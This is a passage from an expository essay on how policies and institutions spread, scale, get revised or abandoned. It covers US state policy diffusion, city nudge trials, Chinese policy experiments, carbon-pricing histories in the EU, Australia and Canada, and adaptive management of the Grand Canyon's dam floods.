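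They also considered changing conditions. In their example, a community that judged its rules only by how they worked in summer would drop its rule on storing food and starve in winter. They calculated that every type of rule except administrative ones would grow most in the long term if combined with other types. For information rules, the best mixture was about 70 per cent information rules and 30 per cent others. Irrigation rules that did best in the last thirty years may not do best in a warmer climate, so a country that copies them everywhere may lose alternatives it will need.

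### Neighbours and parties in the United States

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracks the spread of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. It tests whether a state was more likely to adopt a policy when the earlier adopters were similar to it in location, population and economy, voting, or party control. For example, if 16 states have adopted a policy, about five of them would be among a given state's 15 nearest by chance, so if ten are, the policy is clearly spreading among neighbours.

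Until the 1990s, a state's location was the best predictor of whether it would adopt a policy. In the 2000s and 2010s, location mattered about as much as before, but party control mattered more. In the 2010s, a state had roughly a 5 per cent chance of adopting a given policy in a given year. DellaVigna and Kim's estimates imply that this chance rose to about 7 per cent if adoption was heavily concentrated among nearby states. If one party fully controlled the state and adoption was concentrated among other states controlled by that party, the chance rose to about 9 per cent.

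The estimate for party control hardly changed when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' opinions and migration between states, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect voters in those states wanting similar things. They also found that between 1990 and 2020, when one party gained the governorship and both legislative chambers, the chance of adopting a policy that leaned towards that party rose by about 2 percentage points, while the chance of adopting a neutral policy did not rise. Between 1950 and 1989, gaining full control made no detectable difference.

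Party politics can even outweigh local need. The Affordable Care Act offered states federal money to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 per cent after that. The more Republican a state's voters, the later it accepted, even though more of its people would have benefited. When states first introduced Medicaid in the 1960s, their political leaning did not predict how quickly they joined.

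Learning could partly explain why policies spread between states run by the same party, since a governor may pay more attention to results from political allies. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the policies worked, so they could not test whether good ones spread further. Among the policies that economists had evaluated, party predicted which states adopted the ineffective ones as well as the effective ones. Policies used to spread between neighbours, but that is not clear evidence of learning either, because competition and shared preferences could also explain it.

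### Whether officials act on results

Learning is easier to test for when a government has run a trial itself. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examines 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. The trials tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. Conditions for learning were unusually good because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and lawyers had already approved them.

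The cities later used the tested message in only 27 per cent of cases, and the results made little difference to that choice. They adopted 25 per cent of the messages that seemed to do harm, 25 per cent of those with a positive but insignificant effect, and 30 per cent of those with a significant positive effect. But adoption rose from 17 per cent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent for the third with the largest. With only about 24 trials in each third, this difference could be chance, or officials may have responded to large effects.

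Whether the city already sent a similar letter or email before the trial mattered much more. Cities that did adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases, while those that had created the message for the trial kept it in only 6 of 52. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia. Rewording a letter that goes out every month is easy, but sending a new one requires somebody to take on a new task permanently. When they asked city officials what would help, the officials rated priority from their leaders as most useful and stronger evidence and reminders as least useful.

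If the cities had adopted every effective message, the outcomes they wanted to improve would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points, rather than the 0.9 they actually gained.

Mayors in Brazil were more responsive to evidence. At a convention in 2016, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited a random selection of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers increase payment (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities were using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised this share by 10 percentage points, while being invited raised it by about 4 points, since most invited mayors did not attend.

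In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered Brazilian officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Officials were willing to give up about $36 on average, from a budget the researchers provided, to see a study's results. They valued large studies more than small ones but did not prefer studies from poorer countries, whose conditions might be closer to Brazil's. About a quarter did not change their beliefs after seeing a result.

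The American and Brazilian findings are compatible. Many of the Brazilian mayors may not have known how well reminder letters worked, so information could change what they did. The American cities had the information but often had no routine for acting on it. DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message. The session may also have worked by drawing attention to unpaid taxes or simply by recommending the letters, though it did not increase the use of financial incentives for taxpayers.

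The design of an experiment can affect whether officials trust it. In *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, McFadgen and Huitema (2017) surveyed Dutch officials and council members about 14 local experiments in adapting to climate change. In one, called De Kerf, engineers cut through a coastal dune to see whether natural processes could restore the land behind it without making flooding more likely.

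McFadgen and Huitema distinguished three designs for experiments. In a technocratic experiment, experts work apart from policymakers until they present the results. In a boundary experiment, officials, experts and local people design and run it together. In an advocacy experiment, policymakers have already chosen a solution and want to build support for it. The table gives average scores out of five.

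| Design | Credible | Relevant to policy | Fair to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic (5 experiments) | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Boundary (3 experiments) | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Advocacy (6 experiments) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Researchers had expected the technocratic experiments to be the most credible because independent experts ran them, but officials found them the least credible. A government that wants others to copy a successful flood scheme may therefore gain more trust by involving local people than by leaving it to independent experts.

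The scores come from only 74 people and measure opinions, not decisions. Officials whose own organisation had started an experiment rated it more highly. About 40 per cent of those who replied had never heard of the experiment in their area, so they could not learn from it. Huitema and colleagues add that political interest may have moved on by the time an experiment produces results.

### Why success shrinks when copied

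A government that copies a successful policy often gets a smaller effect than the original, partly because of luck and publication bias. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared academic trials of nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice, with all the trials run by two units that test nudges for US governments. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the units' trials. They attributed most of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

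The gap shows that someone who chose nudges from journals would have expected far too much. Because the two sets tested different nudges, though, we can't conclude that any particular nudge lost five-sixths of its effect when a government copied it. In the 73 city trials, the average effect was 1.9 percentage points on a starting level of about 15 per cent, which may still be worthwhile for a message that costs almost nothing.

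A policy that succeeds in one place can also work less well elsewhere because the first place was unusual. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments that the central government ran in selected areas between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policies.

China's planning commission wanted representative sites, but in 81 per cent of the experiments, the chosen areas were richer on average than those left out. Part of the reason was political. Local leaders who took part in successful experiments were more likely to be promoted, and leaders with better career prospects took part in more experiments. When a ministry's new head had previously worked in a province, the ministry gave that province about 29 per cent more experiments.

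Local governments also tried harder during a trial, spending about 5 per cent more on the policy area. Leaders with stronger career incentives increased spending the most. When a policy became national, places that had not taken part in the trial did not raise their spending in the same way.

The central government did not fully account for these advantages. Wang and Yang examined experiments in counties that received unexpected income from land sales for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled, the policy it was testing was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. A policy's chance of national adoption therefore depended partly on how much money the test county had to spend.

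Wang and Yang estimated that policies' effects on local economic growth were 74 per cent smaller in the rest of the country than at the trial sites. The trial sites' favourable conditions and extra effort could explain much of this gap. So could luck, because the government extended policies that had looked good in trials, and some may have looked good by chance. The gap also does not show that China would have done better without trials, because the government might then have adopted worse policies.

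A policy that helps the places that test it can harm others. One Chinese reform gave counties more control over money by letting them deal directly with their provincial government. Richer counties grew faster under the reform and poorer ones did worse, and Wang and Yang calculated that applying it everywhere would have had no net effect. The reform looked good at first because the early sites were rich. Later rounds included poorer counties, and the government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending the reform nationwide.

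China tested carbon trading in five major cities and two provinces, all among its most developed areas, and introduced it nationally in 2021 after a single round of trials. The 13 per cent cut in emissions that evaluators found in the pilots may therefore be a poor guide to the national scheme's effect. The national cut could be smaller, because poorer provinces might enforce the rules less strictly, or larger, because they might have old power stations whose emissions are cheap to cut.

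Copied institutions can also fail because they depend on other institutions. Currie and colleagues suggest that the success of stay-at-home orders during the Covid-19 pandemic depended partly on a country's laws, its wealth and its attitudes to personal liberty. A government that copies only the order does not copy the conditions that made people follow it. Local governments can sometimes adapt a policy to local conditions, if the central government lets them. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that tighter central control in China after 2013 reduced such adaptation, often at an economic cost.

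### When copying is likely to work

Suppose gas use fell by 12 per cent in a district that piloted a heat-pump subsidy, and another region wants to copy the scheme. The subsidy is more likely to have caused the fall if the district had a proper comparison group and was not the best of thirty pilots. The region should also check whether it resembles the district in ways that affect the outcome, such as the age of the houses and the number of installers. Which party runs the district has little bearing on whether the subsidy worked there or would work in the region.

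The region needs to find out what the district did to get its result. If the district hired twenty temporary advisers to help households apply, the region should budget for advisers too or expect a smaller cut. It can also calculate whether the subsidy would still be worthwhile if the effect were much smaller. If the effect shrank by 74 per cent, as in China, the cut would be about 3 per cent. This is a stress test, not a forecast, because gas use in this region may have little in common with economic growth in Chinese counties. The region can introduce the subsidy widely if a 3 per cent cut is enough to make it worthwhile, but should try it in a few districts first if it needs 5 per cent.

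The American cities' experience suggests making the subsidy part of an existing routine. The region could offer it through the energy bills households already receive, and make a named official responsible for it after the launch team leaves.

Finally, the region could test the subsidy again while copying it, by choosing by lottery which districts start first and comparing their gas use with that of the districts still waiting. If gas use fell by only 3 per cent more in the districts that started first, the next region to consider the subsidy would have two results to go on, including one from a place that nobody had chosen because the subsidy seemed likely to work there.

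## How institutions are revised or abandoned

Suppose a region copies its neighbour's heat-pump subsidy, tests it properly, and finds that gas use hardly changes. The region should then change or end the subsidy, but governments often do neither, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the evidence.

### Who keeps a failed policy going

By the time the result arrives, the subsidy has made some people better off. Installers have taken on staff, a manufacturer has opened a factory, and a team of officials runs the scheme. If the subsidy ends, each of them loses a lot, while each taxpayer saves a few pounds a year. The installers will lobby to keep it, and most taxpayers will not notice that it exists.

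Sometimes the people who could end an institution are the ones who gain from it. Currie and colleagues point out that a minority can design institutions for its own benefit, as the colonists of Latin America did. Such an institution works for its designers, though everyone else may think it has failed.

Switching to a new institution also has drawbacks. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) note in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* that people usually know the advantages and disadvantages of an existing arrangement better than those of its replacement. People have also bought equipment and learned skills that suit the old rules.

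In a simple model of institutional change by Richerson and colleagues, reformers and defenders each recruit supporters, and the more powerful side wins. Suppose a country has 100 citizens, and ten of those who oppose a reform have three votes each because they own newspapers or fund campaigns. With 55 citizens in favour, the reform loses by 65 votes to 55. It passes only when more than 60 are in favour. If support grows by one citizen a year from 40, the law stays the same for twenty years and changes in the twenty-first, although opinion has moved steadily.

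They think this model fits same-sex marriage, which became legal rather suddenly, and climate policy, where polls show majorities for action but the fossil-fuel industry can still block most of it. But the model is easy to fit to any outcome, because one can always say that the losing side had less power. It explains an outcome only if someone measures power beforehand, for example by counting campaign donations.

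Old opinions can also outweigh present ones. *Institutional dynamics and learning networks* (Poon, Flack and Krakauer, 2022) models an institution as a ledger in which people record support and opposition. People see only the running total, which influences their own opinions. If 60 people in 100 record support each year and 40 record opposition, the total rises by 20 a year and reaches 600 after 30 years. If the proportions then reverse, the total takes another 30 years to return to zero, and the institution looks popular the whole time. The model shows that institutions can resist change without anyone deliberately blocking it, but not how often this happens.

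### The overadvocacy trap

Officials have their own reason to keep a failed programme, because they usually had to promise success to get it adopted. Campbell called this the overadvocacy trap. Rivals for office make it worse by exaggerating their own proposals. Even a programme that does some good will then probably fall short of what its sponsors promised. A minister who said a subsidy would halve gas use is in trouble if gas use falls by a tenth, though that cut may be well worth the money.

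Campbell thought academics who advise governments fall into the same trap. They recommend policies with more confidence than their science justifies and then take little interest in what happens when a government follows their advice.

In his 1969 paper, Campbell offered satirical advice to administrators who needed a good result. One method was to collect testimonials from grateful participants, preferably signed. Another was to compare people who completed a training course with people who dropped out. Suppose 58 of 100 trainees find work and would have done so without the course. They include 42 of the 60 who finished it (70 per cent) and 16 of the 40 who dropped out (40 per cent). The administrator can report that the course raised employment by 30 percentage points, when the gap arose because the determination that helped people finish the course also helped them find work.

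Campbell's solution was to try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if nothing had improved. Policy B has to be plausible and ready from the start, because otherwise ending Policy A looks like giving up. He also wanted a moratorium on research that judges individual administrators, since people who fear for their jobs will sabotage the measurements.

The rule can take a long time to find a good policy. Suppose three in ten candidate policies work, and a five-year trial passes 80 per cent of those that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. About 27 per cent of policies will pass, so a government that tries one at a time will need between three and four trials on average, or about 18 years. The policy it keeps has an 87 per cent chance of working.

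Campbell's wording also omits a comparison he insisted on elsewhere, between what happened under a policy and what would have happened without it. If emissions stayed level under Policy A but would have risen by 10 per cent without it, a government that follows the rule literally will find no improvement and drop a policy that worked.

Announcing Policy B can also weaken Policy A. A steel company choosing a furnace that will last 20 years has little reason to pay extra for a clean one if the carbon price may disappear in five. The government could promise that anyone who invests during the trial will keep the same terms afterwards, but this is easier for a subsidy than for a carbon price. Campbell's remedy is therefore better suited to a speeding crackdown, which drivers respond to within weeks.

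### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden of proof from the law's opponents, who would otherwise need a majority to repeal it, to its supporters, who need a majority to renew it.

Suppose a bill passes only if three bodies agree, and each independently misjudges whether a law is good 20 per cent of the time. If repeal also requires all three to agree, they will repeal 51 per cent of bad laws and fewer than 1 per cent of good ones. With a sunset clause, a law lapses unless all three agree to renew it. More than 99 per cent of bad laws will then lapse, but so will 49 per cent of good ones. A sunset clause therefore ends more errors of commission but causes more errors of omission.

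Legislatures readily renew institutions that come up for review. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Some later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took up a lot of legislators' time. Texas has kept its system, under which most state agencies cease to exist after about twelve years unless the legislature renews them. It has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright since 1977 and renewed the great majority, often with changes to how they work. The Texas reviews seem more useful for revising institutions than for eliminating them.

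A policy can also expire before there is enough evidence to judge it. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. Owners could keep what they already had, so millions of large magazines remained in use. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, thought it premature to reach a definite verdict on the ban's effect on gun crime, and expected any effect to be small. The ban lapsed that year because Congress did not renew it. Most rules about long-lived equipment have this problem, because old equipment stays in use. If a government bans new gas boilers for five years, most homes will still have an old one when the ban ends.

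People also change their behaviour as a policy's expiry date approaches. When a US tax credit for wind power was due to expire at the end of 2012, developers hurried to finish their projects. They installed about 13 gigawatts that year but only about 1 gigawatt in 2013, even though Congress renewed the credit that January. Neither figure is a good guide to what a permanent credit would achieve.

A mandatory review is milder than an expiry date. Somebody must report on the law by a certain date, but the law continues whatever the report concludes. This avoids a rush to renew the law before a deadline and the risk of losing a good law by accident. But people who want to keep a failed policy can ignore the report.

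### How Europe repaired its carbon market

The European Union's carbon market requires power stations and factories to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of permits, and companies trade them. The market began in 2005 with a three-year phase that the EU had described in advance as a period of learning.

EU governments had no reliable record of each plant's emissions, so they handed out emissions permits based on estimates. In April 2006 the first verified figures showed that companies had received more permits than they needed. The price, which had been about €30, roughly halved within days. Companies could not save permits for the next phase, and by the end of 2007 a permit was almost worthless. But the EU now had measured emissions to work with, and it set a tighter limit from 2008.

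Then a recession reduced industrial output, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. This time they could save their unused permits, and by 2013 the surplus was about two billion permits, or roughly a year's emissions. In April 2013 the European Parliament voted 334 to 315 against delaying the sale of 900 million permits, and the price fell below €3.

Whether the EU's carbon market failed depends on what it was expected to do, though many people concluded that it had. Emissions stayed below the limit, as the law required. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimated that the EU's total emissions between 2008 and 2016 were 3.8 per cent lower than they would have been without the market. Companies may have cut emissions because they expected permits to become scarce later. But a permit price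 of €3 gave them little reason to build cleaner plants.

The EU treated the surplus as a fault to repair. Parliament accepted a revised version of the delay in July 2013. Since 2019 a reserve has automatically withheld permits from sale when the surplus is large, and later reforms made the limit fall faster. The permit price first passed €100 in February 2023. By 2024 the plants in the market emitted about half as much as in 2005, though subsidies for renewable power and other policies also contributed.

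Inertia helped the market survive the years when it looked like a failure, because abolishing the market would have required a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in Parliament and a large majority of national governments. The same requirements also slowed its repair.

The revisions continued in 2026. That January, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods took full effect, and the EU began to withdraw free permits from its own producers of those goods. The EU also postponed the start of a second market, for heating and road fuel, from 2027 to 2028 amid worries about household fuel bills. The 2023 reforms required the Commission to report on several possible changes to the main market by July 2026, and some governments and manufacturers wanted to use the review to loosen the limit. Unlike the earlier repairs, which responded to evidence about the surplus,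 the postponement responded to what voters might think of an untried policy.

### Australia's repeal

In July 2012, Australia began charging several hundred of its largest emitters 23 Australian dollars per tonne of carbon. The carbon price was politically weak from the start because Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. Opposition leader Tony Abbott promised to "axe the tax" and won the September 2013 election. Parliament repealed the price in July 2014.

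By then there was some evidence that the carbon price was working. O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014), in *Impact of the Carbon Price on Australia's Electricity Demand, Supply and Emissions*, estimated that it had prevented 11 to 17 million tonnes of emissions from the main electricity grid over two years, or about 3 to 6 per cent of the grid's emissions. They also estimated that it had raised household electricity prices by about 10 per cent.

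Emissions from the grid fell during the trial of the carbon price and rose in the year after its repeal, which suggests that the price worked, but both changes overstate the effect a permanent price would have had. The companies that ran hydroelectric dams had expected the price to be short-lived, so they released more water than usual while their electricity was earning more. After the repeal, their reservoirs were low and coal plants ran more.

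Australia abandoned its carbon price because of an election, not because the price had failed to cut emissions. Voters could reasonably have decided that the cuts were not worth the higher bills, which would be a judgment on the policy's results. It is hard to tell whether they did, because the election was also about asylum seekers, the economy and the governing party's long leadership struggle. An election result, like the result of a policy bundle, does not show which part was responsible.

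Abbott's Policy B was a fund of 2.55 billion Australian dollars to pay companies to reduce their emissions. Unlike Campbell's Policy B, it was a first choice, and his party had settled on it before anyone could judge Policy A. Elements of carbon pricing later returned. Since 2023, Australia's largest industrial sites have had to keep within emissions limits that tighten each year, and they can trade credits with one another.

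### Canada's consumer charge

From 2019, Canada's federal government charged for the carbon in petrol, natural gas and other fuels in provinces without an equivalent price of their own. The charge started at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne and reached 80 in April 2024, which added almost 18 cents to a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90 per cent of the money to households. A family of four in Ontario received 1,120 Canadian dollars in 2024–25, and the Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent analyst, calculated that most households got back more than they paid in the charge.

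Canadian drivers saw the carbon charge every time they filled up, but the rebate reached their bank accounts only four times a year, and many did not know what it was for. As a result, the rebate did not create the millions of defenders for the policy that it should have. The Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax", the slogan Australia's opposition had used. In 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which weakened its argument that everyone should face the same price.

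Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. He cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, saying it had become too divisive, but kept the separate price on industry. His Liberal Party won the election four weeks later. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research organisation, had estimated in 2024 that the consumer charge would account for 8 to 14 per cent of the emissions cuts that Canada's policies would achieve by 2030, and the industrial price for considerably more.

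This was a more considered decision than Australia's, since he kept the more effective of the two prices and dropped the other. But these figures were projections, and the charge's measured effect played little part in the decision. Good measurements would not have been enough to save the charge either. British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax on the same day, after almost 17 years, although evaluators had credited it with cutting emissions by about 5 per cent.

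### Institutions that disappear with their groups

In Europe, Australia and Canada, people decided what to do with the policy. An institution can also disappear because the group that uses it collapses or joins another group. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives a hypothetical example about harbour gangs. Neighbouring gangs might not see a gang's good bookkeeping, so they would not copy it. The practice could still spread if gangs with bad bookkeeping broke up and gangs with good bookkeeping grew or divided.

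Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, used anthropologists' records of clans in New Guinea to estimate how fast this process can work. They calculated the share of clans that disappeared over a known period and converted it to a rate per 25-year generation. If 20 out of 100 clans disappeared in 50 years, for example, the rate would be about 11 per cent per generation.

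In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Peter Turchin summarises research in which between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups disappeared in each generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, whose wars were especially well documented, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each generation. Typically, a clan's members went to live with relatives in other clans after losing a war. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) gives a lower figure of 10 per cent from the same research.

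Suppose 10 per cent of clans have a rule that makes them better at cooperating, only clans without it disappear, and the surviving clans divide to fill the gaps. If e is the share of clans without the rule that disappear in each generation, the ratio of clans with the rule to clans without it is multiplied each generation by

1 / (1 − e).

For the rule to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans, the ratio of clans with the rule to clans without it has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. This takes 24 generations, or about 600 years, at the median rate of 16.7 per cent, and about 1,040 years at 10 per cent. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a useful trait would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

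Even this is probably too fast, because the calculation assumes that clans with the better rule never disappear. If they disappeared half as often as the others, the process would take about 1,150 years at the median rate. Turchin adds that clans vanish often but whole peoples rarely do, which is one reason New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Neighbouring clans share many of their institutions, so the loss of one clan may not remove any institution.

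It is also unclear how often groups are the right unit to study. Zhang and Mace note that a defeated group can cease to exist without many deaths, because its survivors join the winners and may bring some of their customs with them. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) reports that fieldwork in two regions with many ethnic groups did not support the predictions that the cultural group is the unit that evolves or that selection makes culture more uniform. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes a more general objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People learn from many members of their community, not from one cultural "parent", so there may be no clear line of descent for selection to act on.

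These objections matter less where groups have written rules and definite boundaries. When a company goes bankrupt, for instance, its internal rules usually end with it, and this can happen within a few years.

### Deliberate and natural selection

Richerson and colleagues distinguish deliberate selection, in which people choose which institutions to keep, from natural selection, in which some groups survive and others do not. They compare this to Darwin's distinction between breeders, who choose which animals to mate, and nature, where no one chooses. Polynesian voyagers with better boats were more likely to reach a new island alive, so good designs could spread even if nobody compared them. A shipbuilder who tests two boats in a lagoon and keeps the faster one gets a similar result without deaths at sea.

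Richerson and colleagues see policy as a way to spare societies the second kind of selection. Governments created the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, partly so that war would no longer decide which societies survived. The researchers regard the UN's climate treaty as a similar attempt that has had some success, but not yet enough.

The New Guinea figures show why a society would want to avoid natural selection, which is very slow and works through defeat and dispersal. Turchin cites an estimate that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes.

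Natural selection would probably not produce the right institutions for climate change, even if people were willing to wait. All countries share one atmosphere, so a country with an excellent climate policy could still lose its coast because of other countries' emissions. Richerson and colleagues remark that selection could solve such problems only in a science-fiction world of competing planets, where the losers would suffer terribly.

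A deliberate choice is not always a good one. Australia's repeal was deliberate selection, and so is a ministry's decision to keep a useless subsidy because installers want it. Richerson and colleagues accept this, since they want policy to avoid both natural selection and choices that serve narrow or short-term goals.

In some mathematical models, population, technology and resource use affect one another. In the more complex of these models, the most common stable outcome is human extinction. The models leave out any collective decision to change course, so they describe what could happen if nobody managed the process. They can't show how much management would be enough to prevent extinction.

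## Adaptive management: running a policy as an explicit test

Australia and Canada both learned something from their carbon prices, but neither government had designed its price as a test. Adaptive management means deliberately running a policy, usually for a natural resource such as a fishery or a river, to test competing models of the system against each other.

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the 1970s. Rist, Campbell and Frost (2013), in *Adaptive management*, trace it to a growing awareness of how uncertain management was and to frustration with attempts to predict outcomes by modelling. A model built on thirty years of light fishing reveals little about the effects of heavy fishing. Managers will learn more by changing the amount of fishing and watching what happens than by studying the old data for longer.

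The procedure has five steps:

1. Managers, scientists and the people who use the resource agree on goals and write down two or more models of how the system works.
2. They choose an action whose outcome the models predict differently.
3. They carry it out and monitor the result.
4. They become more confident in the models that predicted the result better.
5. They choose the next action accordingly and repeat the process.

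Ordinary trial and error lacks the first two steps. A farmer who adds fertiliser whenever a soil test is low responds to results but does not test any idea about why the crop grows. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found two articles on farming that described this kind of adjustment as adaptive management.

### Updating the probabilities

Suppose the fish in a lake have become scarce. According to one model, people are catching too many. According to the other, warm water is killing the young fish, and fishing makes little difference. The managers have no reason to prefer either model, so they give each a probability of 0.5.

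They close the fishery for a year. If fishing is the cause, they expect the stock to grow noticeably with probability 0.6. If warm water is the cause, the probability is only 0.2. The stock grows. The probability that fishing is the cause is now

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

This is Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of 100 proposed reforms. Out of 100 such lakes, the stock would grow in 40, and fishing would be the problem in 30 of those.

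The update can change which action is better. Suppose a permanent limit on catches would gain £4 million if fishing is the cause and lose £6 million if it is not, because fishers would give up income for nothing. On average, the limit would lose £1 million if the probability that fishing is the cause is 0.5, but gain £1.5 million if it is 0.75. The managers should impose the limit once the probability passes 0.6, the adoption threshold C / (B + C) from earlier.

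A second closure would raise the probability to 0.9 if the stock grew again and lower it to 0.6 if it did not. At 0.6, the two choices would be equally good.

The update only moves probability between the models on the list. If the stock grew because a fish disease happened to end that year, the managers would still wrongly assign a probability of 0.75 to the fishing model.

### Passive and active forms

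In passive adaptive management, managers do whatever their current model predicts will work best and learn from the results. At the lake, a passive manager would start with a probability of 0.5 and leave fishing unchanged. If both models predict that the fish will then stay scarce, twenty more years of monitoring will leave the probability at 0.5.

In active adaptive management, managers accept some loss now to learn. The stock has a 0.4 chance of growing during a closure, in which case the managers will impose a limit worth £1.5 million on average. If the stock does not grow, they will leave fishing alone. The information from the closure is therefore worth 0.4 × £1.5 million, or £600,000. An active manager would close the fishery if the lost catch cost less than that.

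The active form is not always better. If a year's closure cost £1 million, the managers would do better without the test. Westgate and colleagues note that researchers define the two forms differently, and that the passive form makes sense when more information would hardly improve decisions.

### Artificial floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, in northern Arizona, holds back the Colorado River to form Lake Powell and generates electricity from the water it releases. Before the dam closed in 1963, the river carried about 54 million tonnes of sand a year into the canyons downstream, and spring floods piled some of it into sandbars. Rafters and hikers camp on the bars, and sand that blows from them onto archaeological sites may protect the sites from erosion. Lake Powell now traps most of the sand, and the bars have shrunk. The river below the dam gets new sand only from tributaries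 such as the Paria River.

A 1995 government assessment predicted that gentler dam operation would let sand from the tributaries build up on the riverbed over several years, and that an occasional artificial flood could then lift it onto the bars. The assessment required a test before floods became routine. *Effects of Three High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River Ecosystem* (Melis, 2011) describes the first three floods, each about half the size of a typical spring flood before the dam.

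| Flood | Size and length | Sand supply beforehand | Effect on sandbars |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 1996 | 1,270 cubic metres a second for 7 days | Not timed to follow new sand | Sand settled high on the bars, but much of it came from the lower parts of bars upstream |
| November 2004 | 1,180 cubic metres a second for 60 hours | Soon after floods on the Paria | Bars grew in the first 50 km or so below Lees Ferry, near the dam; results further down resembled those of 1996 |
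| March 2008 | 1,210 cubic metres a second for 60 hours | After two autumns of unusually large supplies, partly washed away | Bars grew widely, by as much as after the earlier floods or more |

Monitoring after the 1996 flood showed that the 1995 prediction was wrong. Normal releases from the dam carried sand from the tributaries downstream, so it did not stay on the riverbed for years. Scientists concluded that a flood had to come soon after a tributary delivered new sand, and the 2004 flood was the first test of this idea.

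The floods differed in season, length and sand supply, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of timing. There is only one Glen Canyon Dam, so no one could run a control. The stronger evidence came from measuring how much sand the river carried and where it went, which the rival models predicted differently. However, the official predictions in 1995 did not include the better model. It emerged after the test, and a calculation like the one for the lake could not have produced it.

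This lesson took 16 years to become a standing rule. In 2006 the Paria delivered more sand than the amount that had triggered the 2004 flood, but the government held no flood that year. In 2012 it adopted a protocol to hold one or two floods a year when enough new sand arrived. *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) reported that the sandbars seemed to be improving.

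The improvement lasts only if the floods continue, because ordinary flows erode the bars. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026), the federal agency that runs the dam, published an AI-generated summary of a February 2026 meeting. According to the summary, floods still generally built up the bars, but the amount of sand high on the banks was declining because floods were too infrequent.

### What the floods did to the fish

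Officials expected the 2008 flood to reduce the number of small rainbow trout only temporarily. Instead, the survival and growth rates of trout that hatched in the following month rose by more than 400 per cent. Between 2007 and 2009, catch rates of trout rose by 800 per cent near the mouth of the Little Colorado River, home to most of the canyon's humpback chub, a rare native fish. The introduced trout eat chub and probably compete with them for food.

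Scientists wanted to know whether the chub needed fewer trout, warmer water or both. The dam had made the river colder, because it released water from deep in the reservoir. Melis and colleagues sorted the years of monitoring by the two conditions:

| | Fewer trout | More trout |
|---|---|---|
| Colder river | 1991–93: chub did worse | 1994–99: chub did worse |
| Warmer river | 2003–09: chub did better | Not observed |

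From 2003, drought lowered Lake Powell, so the dam released warmer water. Meanwhile, crews removed trout and other introduced fish near the Little Colorado, and the chub recovered. But trout numbers had begun to fall well before the removals, so the removals may have contributed little to the recovery. Because there were no years when the river was warm and trout were plentiful, nobody could tell whether warmth alone would have been enough for the chub to recover.

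Melis and colleagues preferred an active test, in which managers would deliberately warm the river and hold off on measures that might greatly reduce trout until they had seen the missing combination of warm water and abundant trout. The passive alternative was to concentrate on controlling trout and accept whatever temperatures the reservoir provided, in which case the combination might never occur.

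They also reported that only about half of the 1995 predictions were right, and that none of the field experiments had led to unambiguous advice for managers. Walters had earlier blamed inadequate monitoring and natural changes that coincided with the tests (*Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*). The verdict seems too harsh on the sand experiments, which refuted a clear prediction and changed how the government ran the dam, but it is fair for the fish experiments.

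### How often managers run a real test

In 1997, Walters reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large-scale experiments, and only two of those had a sound statistical design.

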